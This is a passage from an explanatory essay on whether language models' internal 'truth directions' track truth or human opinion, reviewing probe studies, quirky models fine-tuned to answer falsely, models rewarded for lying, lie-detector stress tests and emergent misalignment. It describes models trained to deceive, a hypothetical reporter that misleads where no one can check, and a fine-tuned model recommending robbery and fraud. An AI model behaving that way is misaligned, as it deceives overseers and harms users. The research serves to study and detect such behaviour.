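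Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each four-word text gives a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ (the truth rate), both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are drawn at random from the list of possible attributes, so a correct first attribute makes a correct second one more likely.

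A model that has memorized the facts but ignores whether the first pair is true gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ, the truth rate, and spreads the rest over the other attributes. A model that tracks truth predicts the last word with certainty in true texts. In false texts it spreads its probability evenly over all |A| attributes, for a loss of log₂|A| bits. As the number of attributes grows, the difference between the two average losses approaches H(ρ), the binary entropy of ρ. The same formula gave the number of bits needed to correct mistaken labels, and here it measures the uncertainty about whether a text is true.

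With 1,024 attributes and ρ = 0.5, for instance, the loss is about 5.99 bits without tracking truth and 5 bits with it, a saving of almost one bit per text. The saving drops to 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and to about 0.01 at 0.999, so a model trained almost entirely on true text gains very little from tracking truth.

In this language, a false attribute is random noise, and "true" means only the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in the training data. Human errors are often not random. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) explains why this matters in terms of description length. A learner has to memorize random wrong answers one by one, but if the wrong answers follow a rule about as simple as the correct one, it has no basis for preferring either rule. The paper's experiments only partly supported this account. It predicts that models should filter out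 a wrong rule more strongly the more constants the rule requires, but the models did not.

### How a one-layer model separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on their four-word texts. It had only one layer, which combines information from the words so far, and a normalization step, which rescales the resulting list of numbers to a fixed length. In a simplified version, they could follow the whole computation, which takes three steps.

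When the model reads the subject "France", it adds the attribute it has memorized, "Paris", to its activations and subtracts "France". When it reads an attribute, it adds the subject that attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute. After "France, Paris", the additions and subtractions cancel. After "France, Tokyo", they don't, because the model has added "Paris" and "Japan" and subtracted "France" and "Tokyo". The activations therefore have a greater overall magnitude after the false pair than after the true one.

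A linear probe still can't separate true pairs from false ones at this point. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" add up to the same total as those for "France, Tokyo" and "Japan, Paris", because the same four words contribute to both totals. Any weighted sum of the activations that a probe computes therefore also has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so it can't be above a threshold for both true pairs and below it for both false ones.

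Normalization removes the obstacle by dividing each list by its magnitude. Suppose all the additions and subtractions have equal strength, and one number in the list marks the position in the text and is always 1 before normalization. The list's magnitude is √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false pair, so normalization changes this number to 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones. A probe that reads only this number, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies every pair correctly.

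The same rescaling improves the model's predictions. After a true first pair, the correct second attribute scores clearly higher than the alternatives. After a false pair, it only ties with the attribute that the first subject should have had, so the model's prediction is less confident. The model learns this from memorized facts and training to predict the next word, without truth labels or a built-in concept of truth.

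### Memorizing first, separating later

When Ravfogel and colleagues let training adjust every part of the one-layer model, the truth direction appeared late. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a truth rate of 0.99, the model memorized the facts within 1,000 batches of training texts. It then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even in false texts, where the attribute was random. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident about the second attribute when the first pair was false.

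A higher truth rate delayed the change, which still happened at 0.999 but not when every text was true. In the simplified version, which forces the model to weigh all earlier words equally, the direction emerged even when every text was true. A model that can weigh words differently learns to ignore the first pair when that pair is always reliable, so it has nothing to compare.

They also trained small transformers of 2, 5 and 9 layers on English sentences about simple facts, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. The two phases appeared again. But each model saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so these experiments don't show whether a direction learned on one kind carries over to others, the property that made the LLaMA-2 results striking.

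For large models trained on ordinary text, the evidence is indirect. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to its activations raised that probability, even after false sentences. The model apparently uses the truth of earlier sentences to predict later ones, which fits the hypothesis, but the intervention doesn't show that co-occurrence in the training text produced the direction.

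Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from different points in its training. They measured how often it completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding sentences were true. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a true context above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
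|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two abilities grew together, without a long gap or a sudden jump. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a real model keeps encountering new facts, so it never finishes memorizing. They also found no evidence that normalization produces the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. Large models may therefore have the same incentive to track truth but a different mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route. Unlike the related explanation that models learn to imitate truthful and untruthful personas, their account doesn't rely on distinctive writing styles.

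### From a direction to a truthful reporter

The argument for expecting truthful reporting is that a language model works out whether statements are true and stores the result along a direction. Reading that direction takes a few thousand parameters, far fewer than modelling a person from scratch, and training favours simple rules, so it should settle on reading the direction. A commenter on Burns's post who works on eliciting latent knowledge accepted much of this reasoning, agreeing that *if* truth is linear, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the ways to cheat that Christiano and colleagues describe. The commenter thought the central question was how simply a model represents truth, and gave better than even odds that honest reporting would be the simpler rule, at least for some time past human level.

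The experiments support the first step for short, uncontroversial statements. Burns and colleagues note that a probe works only if the model is judging the statement at the time, not just able to judge it. Training a model to predict text rewards such judgements if true statements tend to appear together in text. The SmartVault's predictor is trained to forecast video, which does not reward them. It could represent where the diamond is without any general feature for whether a sentence about the diamond is true. A reporter would then have to learn the connection between words and each kind of fact separately, so 4,097 parameters would no longer be a fair estimate of its length.

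Researchers can easily read the direction by freezing a model and fitting a probe to it. When developers fine-tune a whole model, however, every weight can change, and the resulting model need not use the direction. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student fine-tuned on flawed labels apparently didn't use it, since a probe could extract more right answers than the student gave. A direction that is easy to read therefore doesn't always determine what the model says.

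The argument that training favours a truth feature because it is simple to read also assumes that no rival is equally simple, and nobody has shown this. Burns's list of candidates includes a feature for what a person would say. If that feature is linear too, the two probes are equally long, as in the simplicity argument, and a penalty on weights favours whichever feature spreads the activations further apart. If true and false statements lie 10 units apart along one direction and 5 along the other, the first needs weights half as large to separate them equally, and a penalty on their squares is a quarter as big. Which feature is more spread out depends on the model, and the co-occurrence account doesn't predict it.

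When the directions for truth and human opinion are equally prominent, the labels determine which one training selects. For the idealized learner, which uses extra bits to encode each correction, 1,000 labels with a predictable error rate of 1% add about 80 bits to the total for the truthful reporter. That is small compared with the 20,000-bit advantage assumed earlier, but it is enough to select the direction for human opinion when the two directions have equal length.

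## Do truth directions track what is true or what people say?

A direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Denver is in Vietnam" separates true statements from false ones, but it also separates statements people make from statements they reject. People agree about both examples, so a probe fitted to such statements would give the same readings whether the direction represented truth, wide assertion or what an educated person would believe. These properties differ only on claims that people get wrong. A reporter that reads a direction for what people believe is a human simulator, even if it has very few parameters.

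The co-occurrence account of truth directions doesn't settle whether a model learns what is true or what people say. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that language models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. Suppose 70 of every 100 texts that name a machine's inventor name the wrong person. A model like their one-layer transformer would memorize the wrong name because it is more frequent. When the model later read that name, the additions and subtractions in its activations would cancel, and the statement would land on the "true" side. A statement with the right name would land on the "false" side. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test this, since their artificial language had no popular wrong attributes.

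A model trained on real text might do better than counting mentions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of the texts with the popular but wrong name contain some other mistake that the model can recognize, against 5% of the texts with the right name. The model could then predict the rest of a text better by treating the popular name as a sign of an unreliable writer, and its truth direction would follow the careful writers instead of the majority. The direction would still track what people say, however, so this wouldn't help with questions that all the careful writers get wrong.

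### What labels can rule out

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a probe learns to predict its labels, which match the truth only as far as the labeler got them right. They list properties that a probe might track instead of truth and still score well. Labelled examples can eliminate some of these, provided that someone can supply an example on which the property and the truth disagree:

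| Property the direction might represent | Label that would rule it out | Can a labeler supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| True and free of negation | "True" for a true statement containing "not" | Yes |
| True and written in the style of Wikipedia | "True" for a true statement in slang | Yes |
| Commonly believed | "True" for a fact that specialists have established and most people reject | Yes, if the labeler is a specialist |
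| Accepted by the scientific community | "True" for a fact that scientists reject | Only after scientists change their minds |
| Believed by the labeler | "True" for a statement the labeler thinks is false | No |

Better data can therefore rule out the crude alternatives, and expert labelers can rule out popular opinion, but honest labelers cannot rule out the property in the last row, which is what a human simulator reports.

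Mistaken labels favour probes that track what people say. Levinstein and Herrmann noted that the scientific facts in a collection they used included the statement that humans have five senses, which isn't unambiguously true. A probe that tracked what textbooks assert would fit that label better than one that tracked truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also observed that researchers have to leave out contested or ambiguous statements, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage increases unemployment. This removes many of the examples on which truth and opinion might differ.

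### Statements containing "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that probes can fail on negated statements, a much simpler problem than human error. They used Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They trained their probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b, using statements about six subjects, such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on a seventh subject, scientific facts, depending on the layer. They were right only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". After Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

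A score well below 50% is odd, because a probe that had merely lost the signal would guess. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In their account, truth occupies a plane in activation space instead of a single line, so it takes two directions to describe. They model the activations *a* for a statement as

*a* = *μ* + *τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P,

where *μ* is the average for the statement's subject, *τ* is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and *p* is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction, *t*_G, depends only on whether the whole statement is true. The direction *t*_P depends on the product *τp*, which is the truth of the claim with the "not" taken out. "Denver is not in Vietnam" is true and negated, so its product is −1, the same as for the false claim "Denver is in Vietnam".

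In a training set without negations, *p* is always +1, so activations along the two directions vary together and a probe finds the sum of the directions. Suppose the directions are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2. The probe gives a true affirmative statement a score of 1 + 4 = 5 and a false one −5. A true negated statement gets 1 − 4 = −3 and a false one gets +3, so the probe misclassifies every negated statement. Real activations are noisier, but this effect would produce accuracy below 50%, as Levinstein and Herrmann found.

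Fitting on both kinds of statement isolates *t*_G, which transfers well between models. *Social Priors* (2026) took this direction from one version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and applied it unchanged in 15 models. The chance that it ranked a true statement above a false one was between 94% and 100%. But a reporter has to judge each statement true or false, which is harder than ranking. When the threshold let through 1% of the false statements, the direction identified only half of the true ones in the median model. When it let through 5%, the direction identified 76%. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in small language models, a single direction falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model can't produce grows.

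This answers the objection about negation but not the one about consensus. People who believe that Denver is in the United States also reject the claim that it is not, so a direction for what people believe would handle "not" just as well as a direction for truth.

### Finding Alice's opinion

Contrast-consistent search, Burns's label-free method, can't inherit a labeler's mistakes, but it can pick up features other than truth that also give a statement and its negation opposite values. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann note that the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, add up to 1. When they tried the method on short factual statements in LLaMA 30b, its accuracy was 50% to 57%, where 50% is the guaranteed minimum. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not", giving affirmative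 statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each kind were true.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is general. Take any way of sorting questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. "Are cats birds?" has 12 letters, so p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and the loss is

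[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0.

A probe can be certain that cats are birds and still have the best score the loss allows. Farquhar and colleagues also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be turned into one that gives arbitrary answers and has the same loss. They acknowledge that the proofs don't show that a linear probe could behave this way or that training would produce one that does, which depends on inductive bias.

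So they tested which features the search does find. They took film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

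In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model with additional training to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues got a similarly clear result only after repeating her opinion emphatically several times. They also mention that the probe may instead have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the proposed answer.

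This explanation does not apply to another experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. In the prompt's worked examples, she identified the subject of each text correctly unless it was a company. She got those wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other subjects. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

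The probes that Farquhar and colleagues fitted to correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. Alice's stated opinion was random, so it was wrong about half the time, and a few dozen labels were bound to include cases where it differed from the right answer. Plots of the activations for the film reviews show a large separation by Alice's opinion and a smaller one by the actual sentiment, so the model represented both. Ordinary training on correct labels should therefore easily distinguish the truth from one eccentric character's opinion, but it can't do so when the opinion always matches the labels.

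Researchers disagree about how many such opinions a model represents. Burns expected only a handful of truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues expect more, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from features for superstitions and for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Their experiments don't settle this, because each prompt stated Alice's views, and Burns would also expect a model to represent views stated in its prompt. The number matters less for a reporter trained on labels than for an unsupervised search, because one feature for what a competent person would say is enough to create the problem.

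### What a character believes

Models can write in the voices of people who contradict one another, which lets researchers check whether a truth direction tracks the facts or the character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five typical people of various eras. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since both kinds are false, any difference in a truth probe's scores would have to come from the character's beliefs.

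With only a prompt to set up the role, the model identified itself as the character every time, but the character's beliefs barely affected the probe's scores. For all 15 characters, falsehoods the character believed scored slightly higher than those it rejected, but both stayed in the false region. Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a second probe to tell the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Two random directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.01 in size, so this result is consistent with the two features being unrelated.

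The model apparently distinguishes what Darwin's contemporaries believed from what it treats as true. But the truth direction could still be tracking present-day consensus, because a direction for that consensus would also be unrelated to the one for Victorian beliefs and would also rate the claim that the aether exists as false.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, got less reassuring results when they tested eight probes that other researchers had built to detect lies or deception. Three models answered questions as themselves and as characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, giving 8,916 responses in total. In the harder version of the test, a true answer and a false one followed the same description of the character, so a probe couldn't use the description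 to tell them apart. Many of the probes failed, especially in this version.

To test what the probes track, von Klinski and colleagues built three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with another property. In the first, the instructions describe a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so, so an answer that matches the character's belief is false. In the second, the model has to put its answer to "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares a right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". In the third, wrong answers in earlier examples make a false answer more probable than a true one. Every probe from earlier work failed at least one of the three tests.

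Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own linear probe on elementary facts, adding cases in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better than the others. The earlier probes therefore failed largely because of their training examples, as with negation. But von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answers correctly in its default role as an assistant, and they define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the assistant would say by default. On all of their questions, the assistant's view, the truth and an informed person's view are the same.

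A truth direction can also change its meaning within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's score along the factual direction from the right answer's score, then added up the differences. A question whose right answer scores 3 and wrong answer scores −2 contributes +5, and swapping those scores changes the contribution to −5.

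Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it a couple of examples made this measure negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction had tracked which answer was appropriate, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples included. They then replayed prewritten conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether it was conscious. In another, it gradually adopted claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. The refitted direction still worked on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, scoring false answers as factual. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% before the conversation to zero afterwards, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

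In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with whichever side was speaking. They moved much less after a science-fiction story that was plainly fiction. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations follow the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it knows. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so making models larger doesn't obviously fix it. These experiments used only a few conversations. The chakra questions are better evidence because there is no agreed answer to whether a language model is conscious.

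It isn't clear why the truth direction reversed here when it held steady for Darwin. Von Klinski and colleagues note that Sturgeon and colleagues put the false statements in the user's part of the conversation, so the model never asserted them. But Sturgeon and colleagues report much the same results when the statement is in the model's own part. A long conversation in which the model appears to have committed itself to a view may affect the model more than a description of a character does.

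Either way, the experiments raise the possibility that the direction represents what the current speaker is supposed to accept, which is distinct from both the truth and a rater's belief. During training, the speaker is a helpful assistant who answers checkable questions correctly, so this property fits the labels as well as truth does. A reporter that relied on it would be right as long as the assistant's accepted views were right.

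A probe can go wrong when the question format changes, so an odd reading doesn't always show what a direction tracks. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied models trained to accept invented facts. On multiple-choice questions, truth probes favoured the invented fact even in the original model, which had never learned it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that every detector based on activations became much less accurate on 13 models that developers had deliberately trained to lie.

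### Claims that a model gets right and people get wrong

None of these tests includes a claim that the model has worked out correctly but that both the people who wrote its training text and the people who label its answers get wrong. On such a claim, a truth direction and a direction for informed opinion give opposite readings. These claims are hard to find, but ten would be enough to tell the two directions apart. If each reading is reliable 80% of the time and 8 of the 10 match the truth, that result is 4⁶ = 4,096 times more likely under a truth direction than under an opinion direction.

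Experimenters need to know the correct answer from a source other than the opinion they are testing against. They also need to know that the model has worked out the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues say there is currently no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or what they think the model knows. If the model doesn't know the answer, a probe result that matches popular opinion doesn't show whether the probe tracks truth or opinion.

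Suppose a model is trained on medieval books and tables of planetary positions. It learns to predict the tables with a calculation that puts the Sun at the centre, although every book denies that the Sun is there. Researchers fit a truth probe to undisputed statements, such as "Fire is hot", and then test it on "The Earth travels around the Sun". If the probe classifies this sentence as true, the direction has followed the model's knowledge against all of its written sources. If the probe classifies it as false, the direction may track opinion, or the model may never have connected its calculation with the sentence. To conclude that the direction tracks opinion, the researchers would also need evidence that the model uses its calculation when it processes the sentence.

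Levinstein and Herrmann make a related point with the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone could make accurate forecasts by betting against every tip, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or trade on them. A probe could likewise extract correct answers that play no part in what the model does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that a representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to count as something like a belief. A direction that tracks informed opinion could meet all these conditions on questions that people get right, because it would help the model predict human text. Only testing its accuracy on questions that people get wrong could distinguish it from a direction that tracks truth.

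Games may offer the most practical test. A model could learn chess from game records and written commentary by players who sometimes misjudge positions. Researchers would fit a probe to statements such as "White is winning" in positions where a chess engine and the commentators agree, then apply it where they disagree, treating the engine's verdict as the truth. The model's choice of move would show what it had worked out about the position. If the model plays a move that refutes the commentator's verdict while the probe's output matches that verdict, the direction tracks opinion. If the probe's output matches the engine's verdict, that is good evidence of a truth direction in chess, provided that the training text contains no engine analysis. A model that had read such analysis could reach the same verdict by predicting what better-informed writers would say.

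## What do models fine-tuned to answer falsely still know?

Claims that a model gets right and people get wrong are hard to find, so researchers create a similar situation. They fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to questions it can already answer, then look for the right answers in its activations. If the right answers are still there, a truthful reporter could read them. But the fine-tuned model's own answers are also reports, and the false labels have trained it to report untruthfully.

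### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 models that make systematic mistakes on cue. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately. Every prompt names a character. If the character is Alice, the training label is correct. If it is Bob, the label follows a rule that is often wrong, as in these sets:

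| Question | Bob's answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Is this the sum of the two numbers? | It is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's most populous city |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | It lies east of the Greenwich meridian |
| Did this author write this book? | The author's first name is right |

A model trained on the first set learns to accept "7 + 5 = 22" in Bob's prompts and to reject it in Alice's.

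Mallen and colleagues then fitted linear probes to activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the one the model is about to give, so the labels don't determine which of these a probe will track. In Bob's prompts, the two can differ. Training a reporter on checkable questions leaves a similar ambiguity, but there the alternative to the truth is what the rater believes, not what the model will output.

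They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true case above a false one. The floor for comparison was the score of a probe fitted to Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was that of a probe fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method runs each question through the model twice, once with each possible answer attached, and fits an ordinary labelled probe to the pair of activations. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

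A stricter test is closer to the real problem, in which people can label only easy questions. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Hard questions involved larger numbers or smaller cities, for example. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered a reported 75% of the gap between them. The share recovered rose with the capability of the model that had been fine-tuned.

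The design partly explains this survival. A model can't apply Bob's rule for sums without working out the true sum first. But Bob's rule for hemispheres needs only a city's longitude, and the best method still recovered 92% of the distance on that set. Each model also trained on Alice's correct answers alongside Bob's wrong ones, so training continued to favour keeping the right answers available. Training on the wrong answers alone would not have this effect.

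### The layer that a probe reads

The good results come from the middle layers. In later layers, probes fitted to Alice's prompts sometimes followed the model's output, and so returned Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The last layer still contained information about the truth. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe there using correct labels for Bob's prompts, it scored 0.862, against 0.867 for the equivalent probe on Alice's prompts. But probes fitted only to Alice's prompts often failed to find that information.

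In practice, developers wouldn't have the answers to Bob's questions, so they couldn't choose a layer by checking which one works on them. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose margin over chance on Alice's questions is at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90 and chance is 0.50, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88.

Ordinary training doesn't choose which layer to read, because the component that produces a model's answers reads the last one. So the experiment is more encouraging for someone who fits a probe than for someone who hopes the model will answer truthfully by itself.

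The label-free methods, such as contrast-consistent search, rarely switched to Bob's answers, but they were less accurate. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the distance when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the prompts, including Bob's, even though its supposed advantage was working without labels. Mallen and colleagues concluded that its real merit is an inductive bias towards features that mean the same thing in every context, and they hoped somebody would build that bias into a method that uses labels.

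They also fitted probes to Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and tested them in Alice's prompts. These probes didn't follow the model's output either, which suggests that the model represents Bob's answers even while it gives Alice's. A reporter could therefore read the false answers too. Mallen and colleagues doubt that a model does this for every character it knows. They find it implausible, for example, that a model trained on ordinary text represents Jennifer Aniston's opinions while processing most of that text.

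Two details of the training may have inflated the probes' results. Most of the models had their weights adjusted only in a small, restricted way. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%, excluding the largest model. Each question set also worded its questions in only one way. With at least ten different wordings, recovery by contrast-consistent search in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 67% to about zero, though recovery by the best method that uses labels fell only four points.

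### Noticing an unusual computation

Developers may not need the right answer if they can tell when to distrust the given one. Mallen and colleagues ran each of Alice's easy questions through the probes at every layer and recorded the list of scores, *x*. They worked out the average list, *μ*, and the way the scores vary together, *Σ*. For a new question, the measure of strangeness is the distance

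√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

which is large when the scores depart from their usual pattern. For example, the middle layers might favour "true" and the last layers "false", when on Alice's questions they nearly always agree.

The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, though they had been given no examples of untruthful answers. They seem to have responded to the change in behaviour and not just to the name "Bob", because they did noticeably worse on the sets about capitals, authors and science, where the models behaved much the same for both characters.

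This works because a quirky model does something different when it answers falsely than when it answers truthfully. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could instead use one mechanism for all its answers, which doesn't track the truth but gives false answers only where nobody can check. A human simulator, for example, would predict what the rater believes on both easy and hard questions, so its easy answers would provide no honest pattern to compare its hard answers with.

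The quirky models are also small by current standards. The largest in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* has 12 billion parameters. *MechELK* (2026) tests models up to Llama 3 70B and includes a quirky-model benchmark, but it describes the benchmark as 1,200 factual questions rather than the original 12 sets, so it isn't a straightforward replication.

### Models rewarded for false answers

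Fine-tuning on labels shows the model each false answer, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers and receives only a score. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used reinforcement learning to train models in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and a larger one for telling a rival the opposite.

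Google's Gemma 2 9B learned to answer every rival falsely, but its last-layer activations on rival prompts still encoded the true bit. A probe fitted to both ally and rival prompts scored 1.000 on those activations, while a probe fitted only to ally prompts scored 0.006. In ally prompts, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, and the second probe had learned to predict the prescribed answer. The two are opposites in rival prompts, so that probe predicted the prescribed answer with a score of 0.994. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

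The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only have read a copy the model kept. In another version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe then did no better than guessing until after layer 16, where it reached 1.000, which suggests that it read a result the model had computed. But none of the models lied reliably in this version, so the experiment doesn't show that a model thoroughly trained to deny a truth it worked out still represents that truth.

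Jayabahu also added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

Most apparent concealment in models that nobody trained to lie may come from miscalibrated outputs. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for true statements and 0.7 for false ones. It answers "True" every time, so a probe that separates the statements seems to uncover hidden knowledge, even though a threshold of 0.8 on the model's own probabilities would separate them just as well. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the reported hidden knowledge to this kind of miscalibration. Probes beat the best correction of the outputs by only 0.008 to 0.076 on the ranking score.

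Ordinary training after pretraining also seems to leave the truth direction largely unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found very similar directions in base models and in the assistants trained from them. A model's answers may therefore change a good deal while its representation of truth stays much the same.

### Bad advice and stock characters

Fine-tuning a model to answer falsely can also change its behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong advice about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Training on correct advice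 about the same subjects didn't produce it. The reasoning model o3-mini also developed it when a grader rewarded wrong answers, even though it was shown no examples of them.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each with its own direction. They took the 1,000 features (of 2.1 million) whose activity rose most after the bad training and added each one's direction to the original model to test its effect. Ten stood out, and the strongest of these is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Adding the strongest feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

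In their explanation, the model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning strengthens those who would give bad advice, because that makes the training answers more probable. This also brings out those characters' other traits. Later work supports this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four open models in both directions and traced the responsible features to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant part of activation space before any bad fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have created it.

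If Wang and colleagues are right about the sarcastic characters, a model that plays one probably keeps the right answers, because it has to know what common sense recommends in order to recommend the opposite. They didn't probe for those answers, but they found that the old behaviour was easy to restore. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar number of examples of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model good behaviour from scratch.

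Misalignment also spread only when a lot of the data was bad. In mixtures of right and wrong examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. The strongest feature was already more active with 5% bad data, when the model still behaved normally on the test questions. A few honest mistakes by raters therefore probably wouldn't make a model broadly misaligned, although developers may want to watch for it.

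### How strongly the model disbelieves its answers

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether the harm depends on the model knowing that the answers it is trained on are wrong. They collected harmless wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them into five grades of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer is Madrid, and one of the worst is that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, on one grade at a time.

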